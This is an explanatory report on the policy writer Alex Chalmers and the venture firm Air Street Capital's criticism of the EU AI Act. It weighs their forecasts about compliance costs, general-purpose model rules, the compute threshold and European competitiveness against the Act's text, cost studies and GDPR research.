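# Alex Chalmers on the EU AI Act and European Technology Regulation

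## Who Alex Chalmers is and which European laws they criticise

Alex Chalmers is a British writer on technology policy and a critic of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Chalmers wrote Air Street Press' newsletter *State of AI* (2023) with the investor Nathan Benaich and Corina Gurau, then a fellow at Benaich's firm. The three doubted the wisdom of a "single, future-proofed legal framework for a single technology". They wrote that such a law assumes progress in AI will keep coming from more computing power and larger models. They also warned against legal limits that apply once a chip or model passes a set level of performance, because companies adapt and regulators are always catching up.

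### A policy writer at a venture capital firm

Chalmers made much of this criticism while working for an investor. In August 2023 they left Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, for Air Street Capital, Benaich's venture capital firm. In a review of the year on Air Street Press, the firm's publishing site, Benaich wrote that Chalmers would lead policy and strategic communications for Air Street and its portfolio companies. Two years later Chalmers had left Air Street. The author's note under their article in UnHerd (2025), a British opinion site, lists them as an editor at Works in Progress, a magazine about science and economic growth, and the author of Chalmermagne, a newsletter on policy, finance and technology.

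Air Street Capital is a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young AI companies in Europe and the United States and profits if they grow. It invests sums of $500,000 to $10 million, and in September 2023 it announced a second fund of about $121 million. Rules that add testing, paperwork or delay affect companies it partly owns, so it stands to gain from lighter rules. Air Street Press' *Staying the course* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the firm's case against the AI Act. In it, the firm acknowledged that it invests in AI companies, that it was sceptical of "the most pessimistic narratives" about AI safety, and that this perspective shaped the essay.

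Some of the essay's arguments also concerned issues relevant to particular companies in Air Street's portfolio. For example, the essay warned that developers of open-source models, which anyone may download and reuse, would carry the same compliance burden as the largest technology companies. Air Street's portfolio that year included Adept, which released two open models.

The argument could still be right. People who fund start-ups hear early about what slows them down, and Air Street's interests also differ from those of the biggest AI developers. The same essay complained that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by those developers, looked like "a closed shop". But Air Street owns part of the kind of small firms it describes, so its claim about what the AI Act costs them needs independent support.

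### The texts and their bylines

Air Street often published in the first person plural, so it isn't always obvious who wrote what. The clearest evidence comes from its monthly newsletter on AI politics, research and start-ups, which has been called both *State of AI* and *Guide to AI* and had almost 25,000 subscribers by early 2024. Chalmers' name appears at the end of the November 2023 issue and of Air Street Press' *Your guide to AI* (2023), which covers the political deal on the AI Act and the late attempt by France, Germany and Italy to remove its rules for foundation models, the large models on which other products run. Benaich's newsletter archive, *Guide to AI*, credits both Benaich and Chalmers for three more issues between November 2024 and February 2025.

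Benaich signed the *Guide to AI* newsletter alone from March 2025, and was still doing so in November 2025, when it was again using the *State of AI* name. The newsletter's comments on Europe after February 2025 are therefore Benaich's, not Chalmers'.

Air Street Press' *Your guide to AI* (2024), an early issue that opens in Benaich's voice, is best credited to Air Street as publisher. It reported that the AI Act had "finally cleared the legislative process". This was a little early, because the European Parliament did not vote until March, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *European Parliament adopts the AI Act*. The issue also attacked the EU's competition review of Amazon's $1.4 billion bid for iRobot, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners, and quoted President Macron's warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produces.

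Chalmers also worked with Benaich on the State of AI Report, an annual survey of research, industry, politics and safety. The essays are harder to attribute because Air Street Press' *Sitemap* pages for 2023, 2024 and early 2025 list titles without authors. None of those titles names the AI Act or any other EU law, and those that mention Europe are about defence. This report therefore draws the case against the Act mainly from the newsletters and from *Staying the course*, which is unsigned. Chalmers joined the firm in the month that essay appeared and led its policy work, so they were probably involved, but the essay should be attributed to Air Street.

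Max Cutler, an independent writer, wrote "Is the EU AI Act actually useful?", and Benaich edited it. The essay's prediction that Europe's rules will probably be obsolete before they fully take effect is therefore Cutler's, not Chalmers's.

| Date | Text | Published by | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 2023 | Essay, *Staying the course* | Air Street Press | Air Street |
| October 2023 | State of AI Report 2023 | Air Street Capital | Benaich, with Chalmers |
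| 5 November 2023 | Newsletter | Air Street Press | Benaich, Chalmers and Gurau |
| 10 December 2023 | Newsletter | Air Street Press | Benaich and Chalmers |
| February 2024 | Newsletter | Air Street Press | Air Street |
| October 2024 | State of AI Report 2024 | Air Street Capital | Benaich, with Chalmers |
| 3 November 2024, 1 December 2024, 2 February 2025 | Newsletters | Benaich | Benaich and Chalmers |
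| 14 August 2025 | Article on the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute | UnHerd | Chalmers |

### The European laws

The AI Act is one of several EU laws meant to govern digital technology. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, counts it among a "swathe of digital initiatives" from the previous European Commission, the body that proposes EU legislation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations collect and use personal data. In *Staying the course*, Air Street used the GDPR as its main warning of what the AI Act might do. The Digital Markets Act, which Fortune (2024) dates to 2023, sets competition rules for the largest online platforms, such as app stores and search engines. The Digital Services Act requires online services to deal with illegal content and explain how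 they moderate users' posts, and it places further duties on the largest services.

#### A product-safety law for software

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) traces its structure to Europe's product-safety rules, which are behind the CE mark on toys and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements before selling it, keeps the paperwork, and declares that the product conforms. Public authorities can then inspect products on the market and order unsafe ones withdrawn. The AI Act applies the same process to software.

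How much a company must do depends on what its system is for. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, contrasts a tool that screens job applicants, which could face strict obligations, with a spam filter, which would not. The law sorts uses into tiers:

- **Prohibited uses.** The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29* gives social credit scoring and individualised predictive policing as examples from the political agreement of December 2023.
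- **High-risk uses.** Companies may sell these systems, but only after meeting the requirements described below. Most of the Act concerns them.
- **Uses with transparency duties.** People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, for instance, or looking at a deepfake.
- **Everything else.** The spam filter belongs here, and the Act asks almost nothing of its maker.

This design does not fully fit Chalmers' description of one framework for one technology. The Commission set out to regulate uses of AI, which is close to what Air Street praised in the British approach. The main disagreement is over who should regulate. Britain left AI to the existing regulator in each sector, while the EU wrote common requirements for all sectors.

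#### What "high-risk" involves

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is on a list in the Act. Bjarnason (2024), in *A note on the EU AI Act*, summarises the list: biometrics, core infrastructure, admissions and assessment in education, recruitment and job evaluation, life and health insurance, border control, and a few other cases where software profiles or assesses people.

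In November 2023 Benaich, Chalmers and Gurau reported that negotiators might exempt systems that do not materially influence a decision from the high-risk rules, and the final Act contains such an exemption. For example, software that only sorts incoming applications by file type is exempt even though it is used in recruitment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

Before its first sale, every other company on the list must look for risks and reduce them, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. It must design the system so that a human can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate and secure. It then carries out a conformity assessment, which it can do itself for most of the listed uses, and registers the system in an EU database. Once customers are using the system, the company must monitor it and report serious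 incidents.

Pieter Garicano, another critic of the Act, gives the example of a start-up building an AI tutor, which would need impact assessments, certificates, a risk management system, lifelong monitoring and audits. This applies to a tutor that assesses pupils and steers their lessons accordingly, but not to every educational product. A program that explains algebra on request, for instance, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

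#### Providers and deployers

Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties. If a software company sells a CV-screening tool to a bank, the software company is the provider and must test and document the tool. The bank, as deployer, must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and tell its workers about the system. But if the bank resells the tool under its own name, or changes it substantially, it takes over the provider's duties.

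This matters for any estimate of what the Act costs start-ups, because many of them build on other companies' models. TechRound's *Experts Comment* notes that a start-up using a third-party model has much less to comply with than one building its own. But a start-up that builds a hiring product on someone else's language model is still the provider of that product. *Experts Comment* also notes that small firms get reduced fees, simplified procedures and access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a product under a regulator's supervision.

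#### The separate chapter on general-purpose models

A law that sorts AI systems by purpose is hard to apply to a model that has no particular purpose. Bruegel's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* says that regulators can assess the risks of older, single-purpose AI reasonably well, but that people can use a model like ChatGPT for an almost infinite range of purposes. The 2021 proposal focused on applications. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, lawmakers had to decide whether the company that trains a model should have separate duties from the companies that build products with it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls this one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics of the negotiations.

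They settled on a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. Every provider must adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also write technical documentation and give product builders the information they need, but the Act exempts free and open-source models from these two duties unless they are among the most powerful. The Act says these most powerful models pose "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Their providers must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance.

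#### The original timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but at that point nobody had to do anything. As Bjarnason explained at the time, entry into force only started the clock. The intervals that Privacy Laws & Business reported after the Parliament's vote, with the high-risk duties split between 24 and 36 months as in the final text, give this schedule:

| Time after entry into force | Date | What was to begin |
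|---|---|---|
| 6 months | February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses |
| 9 months | May 2025 | Codes of practice ready |
| 12 months | August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 24 months | August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk uses on the Act's list |
| 36 months | August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU law already regulates |

Amendments in 2026 moved some of these dates. But the transparency duties and the wider enforcement framework took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), and further obligations follow until 2030.

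The last newsletter Chalmers signed with Benaich came out on 2 February 2025, the day the Act's first bans took effect. No company had to comply with the Act before then, so anything the two had written about its burden was a forecast.

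## Compliance costs and general-purpose models: the argument from 2023 and how it has fared

Those forecasts mixed two objections to the AI Act. The first is that compliance is expensive and burdens small companies most. The second is that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave the underlying models alone. Either objection could hold without the other, because a law on models could be misguided but cheap to obey, while a law aimed only at uses could bankrupt a start-up that sells a hiring tool.

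The cost objection depends on much of the cost of compliance being fixed. A company that sells a high-risk system needs a quality management system, technical documents and legal advice however many customers it has. A bill of €200,000 is 20% of revenue for a firm with a turnover of €1 million, but 0.2% for one with €100 million. The objection also depends on the Act's concessions to small firms, such as lower fees, being too small to offset this disadvantage.

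The objection to regulating models assumes that harm comes from how they are used. The developer of a language model can't know whether a customer will build a recipe app or a credit-scoring tool. On this view, the developer shouldn't be held responsible, and the regulators who already oversee banks or hospitals should police each use. The argument fails if some dangers come with the model itself, whoever uses it.

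In their signed newsletters from 2023 and early 2024, Chalmers and their co-authors argued for very little of this. They mostly reported other people's complaints about cost, and stated their preference for Britain's approach in a line or two. The fuller arguments come from Air Street's unsigned essays and from other critics.

### The newsletters, July 2023 to February 2024

A month before joining Air Street, Chalmers co-wrote the 2 July 2023 issue of its newsletter, Air Street Press, with Benaich and Othmane Sebbouh. They covered the European Parliament's draft of the Act, which had new rules for foundation models, and described a test by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The Stanford researchers scored each developer from 0 to 4 on the 12 draft requirements that they could check from public information, for a maximum of 48. BLOOM, an open model, scored highest, with 36,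 while Anthropic's Claude got only 7. Taking the better of BLOOM's and GPT-4's scores on each requirement gave 42, so the researchers thought that a compliant model was achievable.

Benaich, Sebbouh and Chalmers accepted that conclusion. They reported that 150 companies had signed a letter warning of prohibitive compliance costs, and remarked that the "risk-based approach" the signatories wanted sounded a lot like Britain's. They gave no cost figure of their own. The signatories they named, Heineken, Siemens and Renault, are all large firms, so the letter is weak evidence of who bears the most cost. The Stanford scores don't settle that question either, because they measured what developers had disclosed, not what disclosure would cost. No single developer had reached 42.

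Air Street made the small-firm argument in its August essay *Staying the course*. Lawmakers later addressed part of its complaint about the burden on open-source developers by exempting most open models from two of the duties.

In Air Street Press' November issue, Benaich, Chalmers and Gurau expected limits on model training to follow the same pattern as American export controls on chips. NVIDIA had designed two chips, the A800 and H800, to fall just below the performance limit for sales to China, and the US government then tightened the limit. When the issue came out, EU negotiators had agreed in outline to sort foundation models into tiers, but had not agreed whether to rank them by size, computing power or number of users. The three added that the slow negotiations would encourage people in Britain who wanted a "more flexible, context-dependent approach". That is the closest the 2023 newsletters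 come to saying that the law should govern uses, and the three gave no argument for it.

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, did argue for it that month. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch compared a foundation model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a programming language gives little help to someone who can't program, whereas a capable model can supply the missing skill. A model's developer can also test for dangerous abilities and train the model to refuse some requests, which the designers of C could not do.

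A few days later, disagreement over this question nearly caused the whole law to fail. Fortune (2023) reported that Germany, France and Italy had unexpectedly rejected binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers such as OpenAI to regulate themselves, with stricter rules for companies offering high-risk applications. In Air Street Press' December issue, Benaich and Chalmers reported the cynical explanation that France was protecting Mistral and Germany was protecting Aleph Alpha. They also pointed readers to a bad-tempered exchange between Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI safety. They took no side. The compromise set some transparency requirements for every model and tougher rules for "high impact" ones.

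Benaich and Chalmers also signed Air Street Press' issue of 4 February 2024, although it opens in Benaich's voice. They predicted a good deal of secondary legislation and "extensive jostling" over how to interpret the new rules. This forecast has held up well. The Code of Practice, which fills in the detail, was due in May 2025. According to Uuk, nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft it, and it came out on 10 July.

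### How lawmakers came to regulate models

Critics often say that the Commission wrote a law about uses of AI, and that ChatGPT then took the negotiators by surprise and forced them to improvise. Uuk, who heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Tegmark co-founded, responded to this account in July 2026 without naming Chalmers. Uuk helped to shape the rules in question, so the response is a participant's account.

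The institute and others told the Commission in August 2021 that its draft did not address general-purpose AI. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested that such systems might need separate treatment, and France took this further in 2022. The member states had agreed on some duties by late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. Parliament added its tiered rules for foundation models in June 2023, and negotiators merged the two positions that December. Uuk concedes that the original proposal had a gap, but on this account people had noticed it more than a year before ChatGPT made it impossible to ignore.

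This is a good answer to the claim that lawmakers were caught unawares. It is a weaker answer to the November 2023 newsletter's doubt that anyone could write a single future-proof law for AI, because a law in force is harder to change than a draft. The history also doesn't answer Mensch, who opposed the adaptation that Uuk praises.

The final rules put a short list of duties on most providers and a longer one on providers of systemic-risk models:

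| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Free and open-source models | Systemic-risk models, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
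| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and tampering | No | No | Yes |

The duty to inform other companies matters for the argument about small firms. A start-up that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model has to document that product, and it can't do so properly if the model's developer tells it nothing. If the law governed only uses, the start-up would carry the whole burden. Rules for models can therefore save downstream companies money.

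### Where the computing threshold falls

The Act presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer performs, to train a model. Researchers usually estimate the total like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

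Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. It would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

Few small companies train models on this scale. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, the final training run would cost about $14 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up such as Mistral can afford this, but the cost objection is about struggling small firms.

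Most start-ups adapt existing models, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 leave nearly all of them outside the model rules. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, a third is about 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Further training on a billion tokens of a company's own documents would take about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, one five-thousandth of that threshold.

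The November 2023 newsletter had a point about the threshold, which is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing power, so a model below the threshold today may outperform one that was well above it a few years ago. As computing power gets cheaper, more models also cross the threshold, including some that nobody would now call exceptional.

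The comparison with NVIDIA's chips is imperfect. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its developer stopped just short of the 10^25 threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law. A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no such risk. Regulators use the threshold to decide which providers to look at first, and a developer can calculate before training begins whether its model will exceed it, which is harder to do with a test of ability.

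### Air Street on California's bill

Air Street made its most detailed case against a compute threshold in *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, an Air Street Press essay that was online by 6 June 2024, according to the site's sitemap. The essay has no byline, so this report attributes it to the firm rather than to Chalmers. The bill, SB 1047, would have created safety duties and legal liability for developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

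The bill's threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, so a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would have fallen below it. But the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing power in 2024. Air Street warned that if someone trained a very large model badly, its poor performance could become the standard, and the bill would then cover much smaller models. It added that a big company might even do this deliberately to burden its rivals. The firm also objected that developers would have to prove negatives, such as that their model could not help anyone cause $500 million of damage, and that they could be liable when other people misused their models.

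Little of this applies to the AI Act. The Act's presumption of systemic risk depends on computing power alone, although the Commission may consider a model's abilities when it designates one below the threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks, which is less demanding than proving that harm is impossible. The Act's chapter on models does not make developers liable for whatever their users do. Air Street itself credited Mistral's lobbying with removing some of what it considered the law's worst provisions on open-source models.

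Air Street also questioned its own side's slogan that governments should regulate applications and leave technology alone. It called the slogan "true to an extent", but pointed out that governments regulate radio frequencies, combustion engines and encryption standards at the level of the technology. This is also a fair reply to Mensch. Air Street didn't expect to stop all such rules, and that summer Air Street Press thought Britain would probably pass a limited law for the most powerful models.

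The firm was similarly cautious about the GDPR, which it had used the year before as its main warning about the AI Act. It now wrote that the GDPR may "technically" favour big companies over small ones, but that the advantage probably wasn't worth the permanent legal bills and fines to them.

Air Street wrote that bad AI regulation would be "catastrophic for start-ups" but gave no cost figures. In the same essay, it advised opponents of regulation to gather data and show how a law would make a founder's life harder. It had done this in its campaign on university spinouts, using evidence from hundreds of founders. The newsletters Chalmers signed in 2023 and early 2024 contain no similar evidence on the AI Act.

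### What compliance might cost

The available estimates are mostly about high-risk systems, and they differ enormously depending on what they count. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is roughly 5% to 9% of the price, which is a burden, but not a ruinous one. The study behind the Commission's assessment also estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

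Both figures can be right, because a maker of medical devices already has a quality system and needs only to extend it, while a three-person company selling recruitment software probably has none. This is the best support for the claim that small firms suffer most, and it comes from the Commission's own consultants. But it applies only to start-ups with high-risk products, which the Commission estimated at 5% to 15% of AI applications.

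Start-ups expected worse. In late 2022 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, and several European AI associations surveyed 113 AI start-ups in the EU. At least a third thought their systems would count as high-risk. The expected cost of compliance was €160,000 to €330,000, close to the cost of building a quality system from scratch. Of the start-ups surveyed, 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU.

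The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Respondents were judging a draft that did not yet exempt systems with no material influence on a decision, and some may have put themselves in the wrong tier. People who answer a trade association's survey about regulation may also be more worried than most. The 16% includes companies that were only considering a move, as well as companies that would have stayed and dropped AI.

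*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) took a different approach, combining interviews with legal analysis. Costas handled the empirical part, on companies' existing practice and their criticisms of the law, while Hacker and Kilian handled the law and policy. Interviews are a good way to find out where compliance work comes from and which rules confuse people, but they don't reliably establish what the average start-up pays, so the study can't replace the 2022 figures with better ones.

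Some of the cost may come from uncertainty rather than any particular duty. Matthias Fuchs, who runs an automation agency in Berlin, told Cutler that about 60% of the prototypes it had built for medium-sized German firms had never gone into use. Fuchs blamed doubts about the AI Act, and said that some potential clients had banned language models altogether. This is one supplier's impression, and prototypes fail for many reasons, but the harm is plausible, and an estimate based on hours of paperwork would miss it. The doubts also rest partly on a misunderstanding, because the Act requires very little of a company that uses a chatbot to draft emails.

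Nobody can yet check these forecasts against companies' accounts, because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in 2026. The postponement was part of a package of changes that Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls "more cosmetic than real".

### The Code of Practice and enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so there is more evidence about them. The Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Uuk reports that more than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose interests supposedly lay behind the 2023 revolt, also signed. Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show its compliance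 with the transparency and copyright rules in some other way.

The signatures suggest that most large developers, and some smaller European ones, thought the rules were tolerable. They are weaker evidence that complying is cheap, because a company may sign if proving compliance in its own way would cost more, and because the Commission had no power to punish non-compliance for the first year.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from a provider of general-purpose models, evaluate its models, order it to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's AI Office, which had more than 125 staff in July, does this work. A panel of 60 independent experts, who must not have ties to AI providers, advises the Office on which models to classify as systemic risks and can alert it to new dangers.

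Uuk thinks these bodies, and a Code that the Commission can revise without reopening the law, answer the charge that regulators always lag behind. They make the rules easier to update than Benaich, Chalmers and Gurau expected in 2023. Uuk also grants that nobody can judge the arrangement until the Commission has had to make difficult decisions under it. By early December 2026 the Commission had held its powers for four months, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

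## European competitiveness: the argument from 2024 and the retreat in Brussels

In October 2024, two months after the AI Act entered into force, Benaich and Chalmers predicted in the State of AI Report that the Act's early implementation would be softer than people had anticipated, because lawmakers would worry that they had gone too far. They expected this to happen within twelve months. It happened after thirteen, in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The postponement became law in July 2026.

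Politicians can lose their nerve over a law that does little harm, so the political prediction doesn't settle whether EU rules have held back European technology. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the regulation research centre CERRE, summarises the critics' case that extensive rules impose costs, which discourage investment, slow development and contribute to Europe's weak record in building globally competitive technology firms. Any step in this argument could fail. A rule might raise costs without stopping anyone from launching a product, or it might stop American and European companies alike, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

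### What Chalmers has blamed since 2024

Chalmers criticised other targets in later pieces. In an UnHerd article of August 2025 that mentioned no EU rule, they blamed the Alan Turing Institute's troubles on its roots in universities that had done little pioneering AI research, and on a governance system that left ministers unable to change the institute's direction. They also complained that Britain's Ministry of Defence was slow to adopt AI.

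Chalmers covers AI and energy at Works in Progress. In *The bad science behind expensive nuclear*, Chalmers criticises a theory of radiation damage as dubious. The argument is still about regulation, but of reactors, and it bears on competitiveness because data centres and factories need cheap power.

Air Street had also written about issues beyond digital law. *Bringing Dynamism to European Defense*, published by Air Street Press and best credited to the firm, blamed the weakness of European defence technology on capture by incumbents, wishful thinking and a "dire lack of investment".

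These pieces put more weight on institutions, energy and procurement than the 2023 newsletters did. That isn't good evidence that Chalmers's views changed, because an article about a British research institute wouldn't need to cover the AI Act. In the UnHerd and nuclear pieces, Chalmers doesn't give a view on the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act or technological sovereignty, the idea that Europe should depend less on foreign technology. The evidence on whether those laws hurt European firms comes from people other than Chalmers.

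### Draghi's diagnosis

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, made the best-known version of the competitiveness argument in a September 2024 report for the Commission. He attributed most of the gap in income per person between the EU and the United States to lower European productivity, and much of the productivity gap to technology. Outside the technology sector, European productivity had grown about as fast as American productivity over the previous twenty years.

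Draghi partly blamed regulation. His report counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. According to Publyon, a public affairs consultancy, he also blamed a static industrial structure, weak commercialisation of research and a fragmented single market. In the report's figures, funds in the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% in the United States, and European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones.

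Draghi did not work out how much of the gap each cause explained. Critics of the AI Act can fairly cite the report as support for simpler rules, but it doesn't show that simpler rules would close most of the gap.

### Whether the GDPR raised costs and deterred start-ups

The GDPR offers the best evidence because it has applied since May 2018, so economists can compare outcomes before and after. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to measure how the difference between EU firms and similar American firms changed once the GDPR applied. This method removes trends that affected both groups, such as falling storage prices.

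EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%, relative to the American firms. The four economists calculated that firms behaved as if the GDPR had raised the cost of data by 20% on average. This is good evidence for the first step in the critics' argument, but data is only one of a company's costs. If it made up 5% of a company's spending, a 20% rise would increase total costs by about 1%. Lawmakers also intended some of the fall in storage, since the GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data they don't need.

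In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the GDPR took effect. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, which limited the loss. But nobody knows in advance which new apps will succeed, and the researchers estimated that the GDPR would reduce app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

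That is a large effect, but the study has no clean comparison group, because the Play Store is global and American developers with European users had to comply too. The fall in new apps is therefore weak evidence about whether European developers lost ground to American ones.

Jia, Jin and Wagman did make that comparison for investment in a 2018 working paper. They found that, relative to American ventures, EU technology ventures closed 17.6% fewer deals per week after the GDPR took effect and raised 39.6% less in the average deal. Their data covered only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. Venture investment in Europe reached a record in 2021, with the GDPR still in force. The law may have reduced that total, but it did not stop investors from funding European start-ups.

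*Europe's TechReg Paradox*, published in 2025 by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, argues that fragmented rules and legal uncertainty have reduced venture capital investment, reduced app launches and led European firms to relocate. The GDPR studies support the first two claims, at least for the years just after 2018. They don't show that the AI Act will have effects of the same size. The GDPR applies to almost any company with customers, whereas the AI Act's expensive duties apply to a minority of systems.

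### AI products that reached Europe late

Delayed launches are easier to see than apps that nobody built, and critics often cite them against the AI Act. The main cases from 2023 to 2025 have other causes:

| Product | First launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Law responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR: the Irish regulator wanted more information |
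| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | Unclear |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR: the Irish regulator objected to training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, according to Apple |

Meta also withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from European companies in 2024. It told the news site Axios that its problem was with training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not with the AI Act.

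Apple's case is the most informative. Apple said the Digital Markets Act might force it to open its devices to competitors in ways that weakened users' privacy and security. The Act's strictest duties covered the iPhone and iPad but not the Mac, and Apple released the same features to European Mac users on time, in October 2024. That makes it hard to blame the delay on a general European hostility to AI. But it doesn't prove that the law required the delay, because Apple was in dispute with the Commission and had a reason to make the Act unpopular.

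That September, a group of companies and researchers published an open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*. They wrote that "inconsistent regulatory decision making" could cost Europe open models. Meta organised the letter and had an obvious interest in it. Still, the complaint is more precise than most. Even a company that could plan for a strict rule can't plan when it doesn't know whether the regulator will accept its training data.

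All of these products came from American companies. The delays hurt European users, and European businesses that wanted to build on the newest tools. They may have slightly helped European competitors such as Mistral, which released its chatbot, Le Chat, in February 2024, while Claude was still unavailable in the EU. Late launches are therefore good evidence that EU law can slow the adoption of AI, but not that it has stopped Europe from producing AI companies.

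### Counting the start-ups that left

A contributor to Encompass, a website about European affairs, has kept a tally of AI companies that left Europe because of "overregulation" since lawmakers settled the AI Act in spring 2024. The tally later reached 74. An audience member who heard the contributor mention this at an event surveyed their own network of start-ups and reported 136 departures in eighteen months, blaming all of them on the Act's complexity.

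The two totals differ because two people counted in different ways. Neither total comes with a list of names that others could check. A survey of one person's contacts will also miss companies that stayed without complaint and companies that moved to Europe. A founder who leaves to be near American investors may still mention regulation when asked by someone collecting examples of it.

Cutler reports that the Commission aims to double the number of AI start-ups to 12,000, which implies there are about 6,000 now. The 136 departures in eighteen months would be roughly 2% of that number. Start-ups were also leaving long before the AI Act. Draghi found that 40 of the 147 "unicorns" (start-ups that reached a value of more than $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, or 27%. The Commission didn't propose the AI Act until 2021.

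Companies can leave because of a law that does not yet apply to them, so the dates alone don't refute the Encompass writer. A founder choosing where to build a medical AI product in 2024 had good reason to consider the rules for 2027. A convincing study would compare departures among companies with high-risk products, such as hiring software, and companies with none, such as video game makers. If the AI Act is the cause, the first group should be leaving faster.

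### Why the gap with the United States is older

EPICENTER cites a calculation by Guinea and Sharma that information and communication services contributed six times as much to growth in value added in the United States as in the EU between 2000 and 2019. EPICENTER uses this to argue against digital regulation, but most of the period came before the laws that critics now complain about. The GDPR applied for only the last nineteen months, and the Commission had not yet proposed the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act.

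Draghi's figures also suggest that Europe began falling behind earlier. European productivity reached 95% of the American level by 1995 but then fell below 80%, as American companies gained more from the internet. Older regulation could still be part of the explanation. Strict employment law, for example, makes it expensive to hire a large team for a risky project and lay it off if the project fails. But a government would have to change its labour law to fix that, because repealing the AI Act would not affect those costs.

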